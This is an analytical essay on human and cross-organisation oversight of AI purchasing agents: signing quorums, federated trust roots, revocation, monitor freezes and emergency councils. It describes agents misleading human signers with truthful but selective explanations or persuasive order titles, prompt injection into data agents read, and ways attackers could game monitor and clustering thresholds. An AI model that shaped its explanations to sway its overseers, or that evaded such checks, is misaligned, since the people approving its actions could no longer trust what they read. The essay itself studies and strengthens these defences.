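Delays and fixed limits can also help when thieves bypass the signers instead of deceiving them. In October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (The Block, 2026), a summary of Binance's initial incident report, says they reached the wallet-signing systems and authorised the transfers there. It mentions no executives who approved a misleading request. Better screens wouldn't have stopped such an attack, but a check outside the signing systems might have. *Binance says fake job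 interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems and withdrawn the credentials of the engineers involved.

### How much a second reader adds

With accurate screens and recent requests, the quorum depends on whether people read what they sign. A second reader helps only by catching bad requests that the first reader missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

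Suppose the founder and the finance director each miss 20% of bad requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But if the director misses 80% of the requests the founder missed, 16% get past both, and the second signature helps little. At Bybit, the chance that a later signer would miss what the first had missed must have been close to 100%, because the same page misled them all.

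Even when the screens show the order accurately, each signer may rely on the other to read it. To make his check more independent, the finance director could start with the purchasing department's original request and the supplier's price list, and record his decision before he learns the founder's.

The signers might instead divide the work, so that one checks the price, another the delivery address and the third whether the order is needed. Each then has less to read and can read it more carefully. But only one signer now checks the address, so the protection against a false one may be no better than with a single signer.

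The manufacturer can measure this. Over a year, someone outside the quorum could submit 50 requests containing deliberate mistakes. The verifier would reject these requests even if the signers approved them. If the founder missed ten of the mistakes and the finance director missed eight of those ten, he would have caught only two of the mistakes she missed. Fifty tests give a rough estimate, but it is based on the firm's own signers and orders.

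The number of requests probably matters as much as the number of readers. Suppose the agents place 60 orders a day and each order needs signatures from three of the five signers. Each signer then approves 36 orders a day on average. If one order in a thousand is bad, a signer sees one about every 28 working days, after approving roughly a thousand good ones. By then, the signer is unlikely to read the next order with full attention. NIST warns about the same habit in users who learn to click "allow".

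If only two orders a day were large enough to need a quorum, each signer would have to read roughly one order a day. No one would read the other 58 before they went out, so the founder's budget would have to limit the damage from those.

Kodathala and colleagues want the system to protect signers' attention by limiting how often an agent can ask, capping the number of requests waiting for an answer, merging duplicates and locking out an agent after repeated refusals. Otherwise, an agent could repeat a request until someone gave in. These limits can't make signers read the requests, and neither Kodathala's group nor Breckenridge's tested how carefully people do. The first used simulated approvers and language models, and the second deliberately left careless approval out of its analysis.

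### When the agent argues for its own request

Signers often need more information than an order's fields contain. A request to buy from an unfamiliar supplier at 8% above the usual price looks wrong until someone explains that the regular supplier has run out. The agent that placed the order usually has this information, so it is the natural choice to explain the order, but it is also the party whose conduct the signers are supposed to check.

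An agent can mislead the signers without lying. It can write truthfully that the regular supplier is out of stock and omit that new stock arrives tomorrow. If all three signers read only this explanation, they share a source of error, just as they would with a false display. The agent could also write to each signer separately, stressing the price to the finance director and the risk of a halted production line to the founder.

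Kodathala and colleagues require trusted software to describe the action, and they confine the agent's explanation to a box marked as untrusted. Approval covers only the action, not the agent's argument for it. They tested 15 language models as approvers. With the trusted description, the models caught 98% of the attacks, compared with 30% without it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The result is relevant to a quorum with AI signers, but it doesn't show how people would respond to the same explanations.

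The agent would still have influence if its explanation were removed. Agents often choose file names, payment references and order titles, and Sambrook and Sovio warn that such a field can sway an automated checker even when the checker sees no other text from the agent. An order title such as "urgent safety replacement, approved by engineering" is itself an argument for approval. The purchasing system could instead generate titles from the item number and quantity.

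For an expensive or unusual order, at least one signer should verify the agent's reason with someone other than the agent. In the example, that takes one phone call to the regular supplier. The signer should use the number in the firm's own records, because the agent may have supplied the one in the request.

The firm should also store the exact explanation that each signer saw. Leaving it out of the approved action makes the limits of the approval clear, but an auditor may later need to know why three people agreed to pay 8% more. In the Accountability Proof Block, which governs the restart of halted agents, the human's signature covers both the decision and the supporting evidence. For purchases, each signer's device could sign the order and the explanation separately. The supplier would receive only the signature on the order, and the auditor could check both signatures.

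## Trust between organisations without a common root

The manufacturer's five signers have no authority over the supplier, which has its own trust root and signers. Neither firm would let the other admit agents on its behalf. Both could accept a third organisation as their common root, but whoever controlled that organisation's key could then create agents in either firm's name. In a federation, the organisations keep separate trust roots and accept one another's agents under stated limits.

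Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government published in August, sort agent systems into three tiers. The tier depends on the minimum governance that any two agents have in common:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | What a firm can do about a misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which governs every agent | Stop it |
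| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a marketplace they have joined | Stop its own agents, and use the agreement against anyone else's |
| Open environments | Nobody, though participants may adopt shared standards | Protect itself and refuse to deal |

The manufacturer and the supplier have a contract, so they belong in the middle tier. A firm can change tiers without noticing. If the supplier builds an automated order desk for human customers and a customer sends an agent to it, the system includes an agent that the supplier doesn't govern.

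### Three ways to connect separate roots

The simplest method is to exchange root public keys directly, as in SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. Each organisation has a named trust domain, and its agents' identifiers begin with that name, for example manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent-b. The organisation publishes its root public keys in a file called the trust bundle. The supplier's administrator enters the manufacturer's domain name and the location of its bundle, and the supplier's software downloads the bundle and regularly checks for changes. When agent B presents a certificate, the software reads the domain name in B's identifier and checks the certificate using only that domain's keys.

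This trust runs in one direction, so the manufacturer must also install the supplier's bundle for its agents to recognise the supplier's agents. Nor does the trust extend to third parties. If the manufacturer exchanges keys with a haulier, the supplier's verifier still rejects the haulier's agents unless the supplier itself admits them.

The first bundle poses the same problem as the first copy of a root document. SPIFFE lets the supplier download it over an ordinary secure web connection, but that connection relies on the authorities that vouch for websites. Two firms that wanted no common root would then have one for this step, unless they handed over the first bundle in person. Each firm must also install every partner's bundle, so eight firms that all deal with one another need 8 × 7 = 56 installations, and a hundred firms need 9,900.

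OpenID Federation, which grew out of a widely used login standard, saves this work by using a shared anchor. Suppose an engineering trade association runs the anchor. The association signs a statement listing a regional chamber's public keys, and the chamber signs one listing the manufacturer's. The manufacturer publishes a statement about itself that names the chamber as its superior. The supplier's verifier starts with the manufacturer's statement and collects statements upwards until it reaches the association's key. This is the only key the supplier has to install in advance, however many firms join.

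The association can limit the length of the chain, the names a chamber may vouch for and the settings its members may use. Chambers can tighten these limits but can't relax them. But within the limits, the association or an authorised chamber can admit an outsider without asking the supplier. The association is therefore a common root for the members, and a thief with its key could invent firms that every member would accept. A member keeps some independence because it chooses which anchors to trust and can block particular firms.

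*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) lets agents from separate organisations find one another and form teams without a central authority. It borrows the web of trust from PGP, an encryption program whose users vouched for one another's keys. A newcomer proves its identity to an existing member through a separate channel, such as a meeting between their operators. The member then signs a certificate containing the newcomer's public key, identity, advertised skills and the time of issue. A few founding agents, called genesis nodes, start the web by certifying one another.

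Each agent chooses a starting point, either itself or a genesis node, and a maximum depth n. It then trusts every agent it can reach from that point through a chain of at most n certificates. Suppose the supplier's agent starts from itself with a depth of two. It has certified agent A, and A has certified a haulier's agent, so the supplier's agent trusts both. If the haulier's agent certifies a dealer's agent, the supplier's agent ignores that chain because it has three links.

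Any member fewer than n steps from the starting point can therefore admit an outsider. If the depth limit is three, a dishonest member one step from the starting point can certify an invented agent, which can certify another. The limit stops the chain there, but the member can create any number of such chains.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru simulated 1,000 agents that joined within a minute, with five genesis nodes. At a depth of three, agents that started from a genesis node trusted nearly 70% of the active agents, while those that started from themselves trusted nearly 100 agents. The paper also reports a "precision" above 99%, but this measures whether the trusted agents were still running, not whether they were honest. Each newcomer needed two certificates to join, but the rule for extending trust needs only one valid certificate at each step, so this isn't a two-person quorum.

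| Form | Who can admit an outsider | What one dishonest authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange of keys | The firm that receives the requests | Invent agents in its own organisation |
| Chain to a shared anchor | The anchor, and any intermediary it authorises | Invent firms, throughout the federation if it is the anchor |
| Web of mutual certification | Any member close enough to the verifier's starting point | Invent members, up to the depth limit |

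### Why an authority should vouch only for its own names

The first row of the table holds only if the verifier enforces a name constraint, the rule that an authority may vouch only for identities in its own organisation. The web lacked such a rule in 2011, when browsers accepted many certificate authorities and almost any of them could vouch for any website.

In the summer of 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One covered Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept the connections of Google users, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but didn't warn the public. The attack came to light in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Browser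 makers then removed DigiNotar from their stores of trusted roots, and the company went bankrupt in September.

Google could not have prevented this by guarding its own keys better, because the attackers did not need them. If a verifier accepts 100 authorities, each with a 1% chance of a break-in during the year, and any of them can vouch for the supplier, the chance that someone can impersonate the supplier is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With name constraints it stays at 1%, because only the supplier's own authority can vouch for it. A large federation without name constraints therefore has the same weakness as a one-of-five rule, on a larger scale.

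A name constraint can't protect the names an authority is allowed to certify. If browsers had limited DigiNotar to Dutch addresses, they would have rejected its false certificate for Google but still accepted false certificates for Dutch sites. Removing an authority cuts off its honest customers, which in DigiNotar's case included parts of the Dutch government.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies a name constraint to agents. Each certificate names an organisation, and the verifier rejects it unless that organisation's own authority issued it. Many public-key systems use a hierarchy to limit which organisations each authority can certify, but this check enforces that limit without an authority above the members.

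### Whose limit applies

A valid certificate tells the supplier whose agent is calling, but not what the agent may do. That depends on both firms. Suppose the manufacturer lets one of its agents spend up to €10,000 on an order, while the supplier accepts orders of up to €5,000 from outside agents. An order has to satisfy both rules, so the effective limit is

min(€10,000, €5,000) = €5,000.

The same principle covers other terms:

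| | Manufacturer's grant | Supplier's rule | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one order | Up to €10,000 | Up to €5,000 | Up to €5,000 |
| Goods | Bearings and seals | Bearings and tools | Bearings |
| Hours | 08:00 to 20:00 | 06:00 to 18:00 | 08:00 to 18:00 |

Neither firm can widen the result alone. If the manufacturer raised its agent's limit to €20,000, the supplier would still refuse anything over €5,000. A thief who had stolen the manufacturer's root key would face the same €5,000 limit.

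The two firms also have to agree on what happens when a grant doesn't mention an action, such as cancelling an order. Under MolTrust's authorisation format, which Kroehl describes, an agent may do only what the grant expressly allows, and a prohibition overrides a permission.

Taking the lower limit caps each order but not the total. An agent that needs €8,000 worth of bearings can place two orders for €4,000, and both will pass. If the manufacturer meant the €10,000 as a monthly total, an agent buying from three suppliers with a €5,000 limit each can still spend €15,000, because each supplier sees only its own order, which is within both limits. To enforce the total, the manufacturer has to keep a running total across suppliers and check each order against it before approving it.

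### When the same word means two things

The comparison also works only if both firms measure the same quantity. If the manufacturer's limits exclude sales tax and the supplier's include it, the manufacturer's agent may count an order as €4,500 and believe the order is within the supplier's limit, while the supplier adds 20% tax, counts €5,400 and refuses it. The refusal is inconvenient, but both firms notice the problem.

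Errors that wrongly allow an action are more dangerous. Suppose the manufacturer lets its agent "accept" any quotation because, in the manufacturer's system, accepting one only holds the price for a day. In the supplier's system, accepting a quotation is a binding purchase. If the agent accepts one, the manufacturer owes money it never meant to spend, even though every signature is valid and neither agent has broken a rule.

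Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and point out that a standard message format doesn't prevent it, since a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have a different practical meaning on each side. Numbers can be ambiguous too, so the firms have to agree on units as well as on what each field means. The sample grant in Kroehl's paper sets a maximum transaction value of 250000 in the digital dollar USDC. A program that counts in whole dollars would allow up to $250,000, while one that counts in the token's smallest unit, a millionth of a dollar, would stop at 25 cents.

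Reid and colleagues recommend that the firms define such terms in their agreement and that both agents restate the terms before committing. Restating them helps only if the agents spell out the consequence. For example, "the manufacturer will owe €4,800 on delivery" would expose the ambiguity that "quotation accepted" merely repeats.

### When a revocation arrives late

The Australian report includes an example of a spending limit that changes during a deal. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through someone realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

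Across a federation, a correction has further to travel. Suppose a thief takes over the manufacturer's agent at noon and the security officer revokes its grant at once, but the supplier's verifier downloads the list of revoked grants only once an hour. If the agent can place one €5,000 order a minute, the possible loss is

€5,000 × 60 = €300,000.

Downloading the list every five minutes would cut this to €25,000. The supplier could instead check every order with the manufacturer's server, but it would then need a rule for when the server doesn't respond. MolTrust's software refuses in that case, which protects against theft but lets anyone who can disrupt the server stop all purchasing. The supplier could require the check only for orders above €1,000 and limit how many smaller orders it accepts per hour.

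Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period, during which either firm can cancel a deal before it takes effect. For bearings this may add no delay, since the supplier needs time to pack them anyway. A clearance period is useless for information, because the recipient can copy a file before the sender cancels.

Revocation is easier when the supplier wants to shut out the manufacturer, because the supplier controls its own verifier and can delete the manufacturer's key immediately. If the federation has eight members, though, the other six also have to delete the key, and a thief who has it can keep using it with any member that hasn't.

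### Testing a federation of eight organisations

Nguyen and Husain built a simulated federation to see how many attacks such checks would stop. It had eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and five agents that did the work of university offices such as admissions and financial aid. The organisations exchanged their authorities' public keys and had no authority above them. A request had to pass four groups of checks:

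1. **Identity.** The calling agent has signed the request with its private key.
2. **Certificates.** A member's authority issued the agent's certificate for its own organisation, the certificate hasn't expired, and nobody has revoked the agent or its organisation.
3. **Attestation.** The agent's model, tools and standing instructions match the approved versions.
4. **Policy.** No tool call writes to another organisation's records, repeats an earlier transaction or reads sensitive records in bulk.

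A fifth part of the system only keeps a signed log. The 14 attack scenarios ranged from an outsider without credentials to a colleague who asks for every student's financial records. Nguyen and Husain ran each scenario with five wordings on five language models, three times each, and a panel of five models judged whether the attack had failed. They added the groups of checks one at a time:

| Checks in force | Attacks stopped, all 14 scenarios | Attacks stopped, 11 scenarios run at every step |
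|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 40% |
| Identity | 49% | 48% |
| Identity and certificates | 61% | 57% |
| The above and attestation | 76% | 69% |
| All four | 84% | 80% |

The figures for all 14 scenarios include estimates for three of them. For those three, Nguyen and Husain ran only the version without checks and the step that stops the attack, then estimated the other results from how the checks work. The last column averages the published results for the other 11.

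The certificate checks added 12 of the 41 percentage points gained across all 14 scenarios and about 10 of the 40 gained across the 11. Signed requests added another 6 to 8 points. In both columns, more than half of the gain came from attestation and policy, which a firm could use for its own agents without joining a federation.

The name constraint contributed even less. When one member's authority vouched for another organisation's agent, the constraint stopped every attempt, but the models refused 75% of them without any checks. Averaged over all 14 scenarios, that 25-point difference shrinks to less than two points. The average depends on which attacks the test includes, and only one of the 14 was of this kind, so the small figure doesn't make the constraint unimportant. A 75% refusal rate is also poor protection against an attacker who can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker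 who makes four has a 68% chance of getting through at least once.

Some attacks often succeeded even with every check in force. The system stopped only 52% of attempts to plant instructions in data that an agent reads, about the same as with no checks, because the request comes from a genuine agent with a valid certificate. It stopped 32% of attempts to combine private data from two offices, which look the same as legitimate work.

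The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, including 151 for identity and certificates. A call to a language model usually takes seconds, so the added time is negligible. But all eight organisations ran inside one program, so the figure excludes network delays and the time to fetch a partner's revocation list. The attack tests used only two of the eight organisations. They also used small or old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and four of the five judges were among the models under test.

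Ordinary tasks succeeded 92% of the time with the checks and 91% without them, but these tasks can't have included a purchase from another organisation. To accept the manufacturer's order, the supplier's agent has to write it into the supplier's records, and the policy rule blocks any write that another organisation requests. Firms that trade with one another would have to replace this rule with limits like the €5,000 limit in the bearings example.

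The test also does not show how well a firm can check a partner's agent. The software that Nguyen and Husain released lets the supplier compare a report on the calling agent's model and instructions with the versions that the manufacturer approved. But the results come from the simulation, in which the program compared the settings directly. In real use, the manufacturer's own computer would produce the report, and whoever controlled that computer could falsify it.

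### One root for each organisation

A flat federation has no authority above its members, and their separate roots confine the damage from a stolen root key to one organisation's agents. The federation doesn't protect the roots themselves. If one administrator controls the key of the manufacturer's certificate authority, the manufacturer still has a single human root, as does any other member with the same arrangement.

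In ATI, the authority's key also signs the entries in the organisation's log, so someone who steals it can admit false agents and then falsify the record of what they did. A quorum like the one behind the manufacturer's root document could protect the key that issues certificates, but people can't approve every log entry. The organisation would need a separate key for the log, which a machine could use without human approval.

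A certificate doesn't show the supplier how well the manufacturer protects its root. The supplier could base each partner's limit on what it knows about that protection, allowing €5,000 if one person controls the root and €20,000 if the partner proves that a quorum does.

### Getting both organisations to sign a delegation

Inside a federation, one organisation's agent often passes work to another's. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, ask how an investigator can later prove that both organisations agreed to the handoff. Some designs rely on a record that only the recipient signs. This record contains a hash of the delegating organisation's own record, which links the two.

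Suppose a thief steals the haulier's key. He writes a record in which the manufacturer asks the haulier to collect a shipment of machine parts, and he includes the correct hash of a real record from the manufacturer. Anyone who has seen that record can compute the hash. The haulier's signature is valid, so the verifier accepts the claim, though the manufacturer never made the request.

Liu and Yu require both organisations to sign the same record. The thief can't add the manufacturer's signature, so the verifier rejects his claim. The signed grants in the bearings example already contain the delegating party's signature. Co-signing adds proof that the other organisation accepted the job, so a firm can't blame a partner for work the partner never took on.

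This is in effect a two-of-two quorum for each step between organisations, so either party can block it. If the manufacturer's server is down or refuses, the haulier's agent can't complete the record. A thief needs both keys to forge a step between the two firms, but can rewrite the haulier's internal steps at the end of the chain with only the haulier's key.

The signed record also includes a hash of the agent's output, so the delegating organisation signs after the agent has produced the output. The record is evidence for an investigation, but it doesn't show that the output is correct or harmless.

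The extra signature takes little time. In a test across three of Amazon's data-centre zones, all 1,000 valid chains passed, and the records took about 3.7 milliseconds to create and 5.0 to check. In another test, with a live language model, 30 tasks averaged 813 milliseconds with the records and 771 without them. Liu and Yu also submitted 27,000 altered records, and the verifier rejected them all. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not that real firms will keep their keys safe. The tests used separate programs controlled by the researchers instead of independent organisations.

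The design depends on a list of approved organisations and their keys. Each verifier can mark a key as revoked on its own list, but the prototype has no way to share the revocation with other verifiers. Someone who could add a false organisation to the list could sign for it and take part like any other member. Co-signing therefore gives no protection against whoever controls admission to the list.

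### MolTrust's five conditions

MolTrust's protocol deals with that power over admission. It contains the public conditions that Kroehl proposes in place of a person who certifies that the operator of a marketplace or consortium follows its own admission rules. This Combined Evidence Protocol produces a positive result only if five conditions hold at once. They concern the relying parties, meaning the operators that depend on the shared rules:

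| Condition | Test network | Production target |
|---|---|---|
| Time since someone fixed and published the thresholds, with no valid veto | 31 days | 31 days |
| Qualified relying parties | at least 11 | at least 101 |
| Independent clusters of relying parties | at least 3 | at least 4 |
| Largest share of voting weight held by one party | 10% | 10% |
| Largest share held by one cluster | 34% | 33% |

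The conditions are meant to stop someone from inventing members to win a count, which is easy to do. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. MolTrust therefore groups relying parties with nearly the same endorsers into one cluster, whatever they claim about themselves.

The clustering threshold is 0.8. Overlap is usually measured by dividing the number of endorsers two parties share by the number that either has. By that measure, two parties with ten endorsers each would fall into one cluster if they shared nine (9/11, or 0.82) but not eight (8/12, or 0.67). An attacker who knows the threshold can arrange endorsements to stay just below it. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested these thresholds against serious attacks. The production target of four clusters is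 redundant because the 33% cap on each cluster's share already requires at least four (three would total at most 99%).

The operator publishes the data and records its hash on several blockchains so that anyone can check the result. A member downloads the data, confirms that it matches the hash, and repeats the calculation. If the operator has announced a false result, the member will get a different one. But recomputing can't reveal omissions. If the operator leaves out a member who objected, the data will still match its hash and the calculation will still give the announced result.

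A more basic difficulty is that none of the five conditions covers individual admission decisions. They can show that many separate parties have adopted the shared rules and that no group dominates, but not that the consortium was right to reject a particular haulier in March. To check that, a member would need the haulier's application, the rules in force at the time and the reasons for the decision. MolTrust's signed verdicts come closer, because anyone can recompute whether a proposed action fitted an agent's authorisation, but they apply to agents' actions, not to applications to join.

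Much of the protocol also exists only on paper. As of Kroehl's paper of June 2026:

- **In use since March 2026:** agents' identities and credentials, signed verdicts on whether an action is within an agent's authorisation, and a registry that records registrations and violations on one blockchain.
- **Possible to run on the test network:** the calculation of the five conditions.
- **Specified but not built:** a registry of relying parties with verified identities and clusters, the records on several blockchains, a signal that shows whether the shared rules are in force, and a way to check the calculation without seeing the members' data.

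Under MolTrust's own rules, a positive result carries no weight across the network until the first three missing parts exist. A firm can already use the verdicts on its own agents, though. For example, the supplier could block one of its own agents whenever MolTrust's service finds that a proposed action exceeds the agent's authorisation.

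## Who sets the thresholds, who can stop the agents and who answers for them

In a federation or a single firm, somebody has to decide how many signatures each kind of decision needs. Under the manufacturer's root document, any three of the five signers can change the document, the founder and the finance director set the monthly budget together, and the security officer can revoke an agent alone. A single threshold would be simpler, but it would be too high for emergencies or too low for changes to the list of signers.

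### A threshold for each power

Raising a threshold makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common, so the right number depends on which mistake does more harm. The manufacturer might settle on these rules:

| Power | If the signers wrongly approve | If they wrongly refuse | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent | Work stands idle | Theft or damage continues | any 1 of 5 |
| Resume a stopped agent | The fault returns | Work stands idle for longer | 3 of 5 |
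| Raise a budget | Larger losses are possible | Some orders wait | 3 of 5 |
| Change the signers or the thresholds | Every other protection may go | A former signer's key stays valid | 4 of 5, after a delay |

One signer should be able to stop an agent, because requiring more signatures lets more real faults continue. As a rough example, suppose there are five signers who make mistakes independently. Each has a 2% chance in any month of seeing a fault that isn't there, and a 30% chance of missing a real one. If any one of them can stop the agents, false alarms halt work in 9.6% of months, but all five miss a real fault only 0.24% of the time. If stopping takes three signatures, false alarms almost disappear, but a real fault continues 16% of the time.

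Suppose a real fault occurs in one month out of a hundred and costs €300,000 if nobody stops it, while a needless halt costs €2,000. The one-signer rule costs about €200 a month and the three-signer rule about €490. The three-signer rule becomes cheaper once a needless halt costs more than about €5,000.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that vote on changes to a system, makes a similar distinction in its algorithm. A vote to abort takes effect without any checks. Before a vote to commit a change takes effect, the software checks whether a few shared dependencies could account for all the approvals it needed. If so, the software refuses the change until someone reconfigures the group. It doesn't add members itself, so whoever runs the system still chooses the signers.

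### False alarms and hostile stops

Automatic monitors can stop agents far more often than people do. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain-based system of rules for agents that belong to different organisations. The system's monitor freezes an agent if its output differs too much from its recent work, or if it makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task. Only a human can unfreeze the agent. Three freezes within 20 minutes halt the whole mission.

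Under this design, about 2.28% of normal outputs should look abnormal. If every such output caused a freeze and the errors were independent, a healthy mission that produced 100 outputs in 20 minutes would have a 40% chance of reaching three freezes and halting. Another passage in the paper requires more than three freezes, which would halve the risk. The true rate should be lower because two scoring models must agree before the monitor freezes an agent, but Ruan and Zhang leave the measurements to a later paper.

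They recognise that an attacker could halt a mission by provoking three plausible anomalies in 19 minutes. One of their remedies raises the limit from three freezes to as many as six for agents with a good record. Another lets human reviewers remove false alarms from the count. They also propose that after each halt the system should double the period over which it counts freezes, from 20 minutes to 40, then 80. As described, this would help the attacker, who could spread the same three freezes over a longer time.

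A hostile signer can do the same damage by hand. Suppose the security officer has fallen out with the founder and uses a single signature to stop every purchasing agent at nine each morning. Three colleagues need until noon to restart them, so the firm loses three working hours a day.

If three colleagues overrule a signer's stop, the firm could require that signer to get a second signature for any further stop in the next 30 days. Each of the other four could still stop an agent alone if they noticed a real fault. This would contain a single hostile signer, but two working together could keep supplying both signatures until the firm replaced one of them.

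For some agents, a sudden halt is itself the danger. If an agent controls the cooling of a hardening furnace, cutting off its authority halfway through a cycle could ruin the batch or start a fire. The firm has to decide in advance what "stop" means for each agent:

- A purchasing agent can simply stop placing orders.
- An agent in the middle of a delivery can finish it but start no more.
- The furnace agent has to hand over to a fixed control program or an operator before it loses its authority.

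If there is a safe handover, the firm can still let one signer start it. Without a safe handover, a needless halt probably costs far more than €5,000, and the firm should require a second signature or keep the agent away from the furnace.

In a federation, each organisation can stop only its own agents. For shared marketplaces, Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, and circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, that slow or pause trading when many agents act in the same way at once. The members would have to agree beforehand who may trigger a pause and who may end it.

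### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its ARB token elect a Security Council of 12 members, and any nine of them can take emergency action without waiting for a vote.

In April 2026, thieves took at least $293 million from Kelp, a cryptocurrency protocol. The council then moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from a wallet linked to the theft into a frozen one. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that the council had input from law enforcement and that nine of the 12 members voted in favour. Nine is the minimum for an emergency action, so the count doesn't show that the other three objected, though Bitcoinist takes it as a sign of division. Griff Green, a member, said that the council had debated the technical, practical, ethical and political questions for hours.

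Critics on the social network X argued that a blockchain isn't decentralised if a council can freeze someone's money on it. They had a point about who holds the power, because the council moved the ether without the key to its wallet, which means nine signatures could override the account holder's. A rule that lets any one person stop an agent would be reckless if applied to a power like this, which can also take property.

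The council left the next step to the token holders. Frances (2026), in *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit*, reports that only a governance vote can release the ether, and calls the council's public commitment to this a notable procedural choice. Frances relied on the council's statement and had not independently verified the transactions. If the council has only promised to respect this limit and software doesn't enforce it, nine members may be able to move the funds again.

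The council used its emergency powers again after October's theft from Binance. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, reports that $30 million was recovered and that there were renewed questions about who controls the network's upgrades. In December, token holders voted on whether to release 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB from the frozen funds to Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the proposal had 160.6 million tokens in favour, just above the 150 million needed for quorum.

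Someone might capture such a vote by stealing tokens, because tokens carry votes. The 74.6 million frozen ARB is almost half the quorum, so a thief who kept it could in principle have used it to influence the network's rules. A root with named signers doesn't have this weakness, though a thief can still steal a signer's key.

### How AgentCity counts organisations

AgentCity also has a rule for approving a joint mission. Each of R organisations has a Regulatory Agent, an AI system that checks the terms. By default, the mission can go ahead only if

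q = ⌈R/2⌉ + 1

of these agents approve, which means dividing R by two, rounding up and adding one.

| Organisations (R) | Approvals needed (q) | Refusals that block the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |

Ruan and Zhang's description of this as a simple majority plus one is true only for odd numbers of organisations. With four organisations, the three approvals required are just a simple majority.

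The formula also changes the members' rights when the group grows. If the manufacturer, the supplier and a haulier run a mission together, each has a veto. If a warehouse company joins, the requirement stays at three, and the original members lose their vetoes even though nobody has voted to change the rule. Their contract should therefore specify what happens when a new member joins, for example by letting each founding member keep a veto over its own payments.

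The margin doesn't grow with the group either. A group of 20 organisations needs 11 approvals, so a mission can go ahead even if nine refuse. That may be sensible for ordinary work, but it gives those nine little protection from a mission that could harm them.

The count also depends on the Regulatory Agents judging independently, although they come with the system and may all run the same model. The paper simply treats them as trustworthy.

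Humans intervene through an Override Panel of at least five people, which can freeze and unfreeze agents, amend the basic rules and order sanctions. Ruan and Zhang plan to test the system with up to 1,000 agents, but a program with fixed rules will replace the human adjudicators, so the experiment won't show how real panels behave under pressure.

### A payment that the agent can veto

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem through insurance. Its Agentic Risk Standard applies when an agent has to receive a user's money before anyone can check the result. An underwriter may insure the payment for a premium and can require the business doing the work to put up collateral.

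In their example, Andy asks his assistant agent to have $10 changed into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges a premium of 20 cents and requires the exchange service to deposit $1. The signatures needed to release the $10 depend on who made the request:

| Who approves the release | Andy made the request himself | The assistant made it for him |
|---|---|---|
| Andy alone | released | not released |
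| Underwriter alone | released | not released |
| Assistant alone | not applicable | not released |
| Assistant and Andy | not applicable | released |
| Assistant and underwriter | not applicable | released |
| Andy and underwriter | released | not released |

Hua and colleagues call the last column a two-of-three rule in which the assistant must sign. An ordinary two-of-three rule would also accept Andy and the underwriter together. Here the assistant can veto any release of Andy's money, but the assistant and the underwriter can release it without him.

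Andy must sign for the premium before the insurance takes effect. If he declines the insurance, or the exchange service refuses to deposit collateral, the payment can proceed only if he signs a statement accepting the whole risk. But agreeing to insure a payment is different from approving its release, because the rate may have moved or he may have changed his mind in the meantime.

The underwriter has a reason to be careful, because it pays if an insured payment goes wrong, but its interests differ from the customer's. If the manufacturer insured a €4,000 order up to €2,500, the underwriter would bear at most €2,500 of the loss. It might pay nothing if the supplier delivered exactly the bearings that the agent had mistakenly ordered, because the policy covers only the failures it lists.

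The assistant's veto has some value, since an agent that notices a changed account number should be able to hold back a payment. But if the agent breaks down or an attacker controls it, even Andy and the underwriter together can't override it. Andy could presumably cancel and make the request himself, but he might miss a deadline.

For large payments, the manufacturer could require a human signature plus one from either the agent or the underwriter. The human could then veto a payment, and the agent could object but not permanently block it. Hua and colleagues simulated how the standard affects user protection and businesses' willingness to take part, so their results don't show which signing rule works best.

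### Deadlock and capture

When signers can't agree, the result depends on what happens by default. Suppose agent A's grant ends on 31 December and only two of the five signers will renew it. If the grant lapses, signers who want to stop purchasing need only refuse to renew it. If it continues, signers who prefer the old budget can keep it by blocking every new one. One compromise is to renew the grant for 30 days at half the limit, which keeps the factory supplied but still gives both sides a reason to settle.

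The firm could also name an outsider to break deadlocks. In Ruan's working paper on the separation of powers, deadlocks go to a human committee that may direct, override or terminate. Such a power can encourage deadlocks. If the outsider can supply the missing third signature, two signers who expect his support have little reason to persuade their colleagues. It would be safer to let him extend the old terms but not approve new ones.

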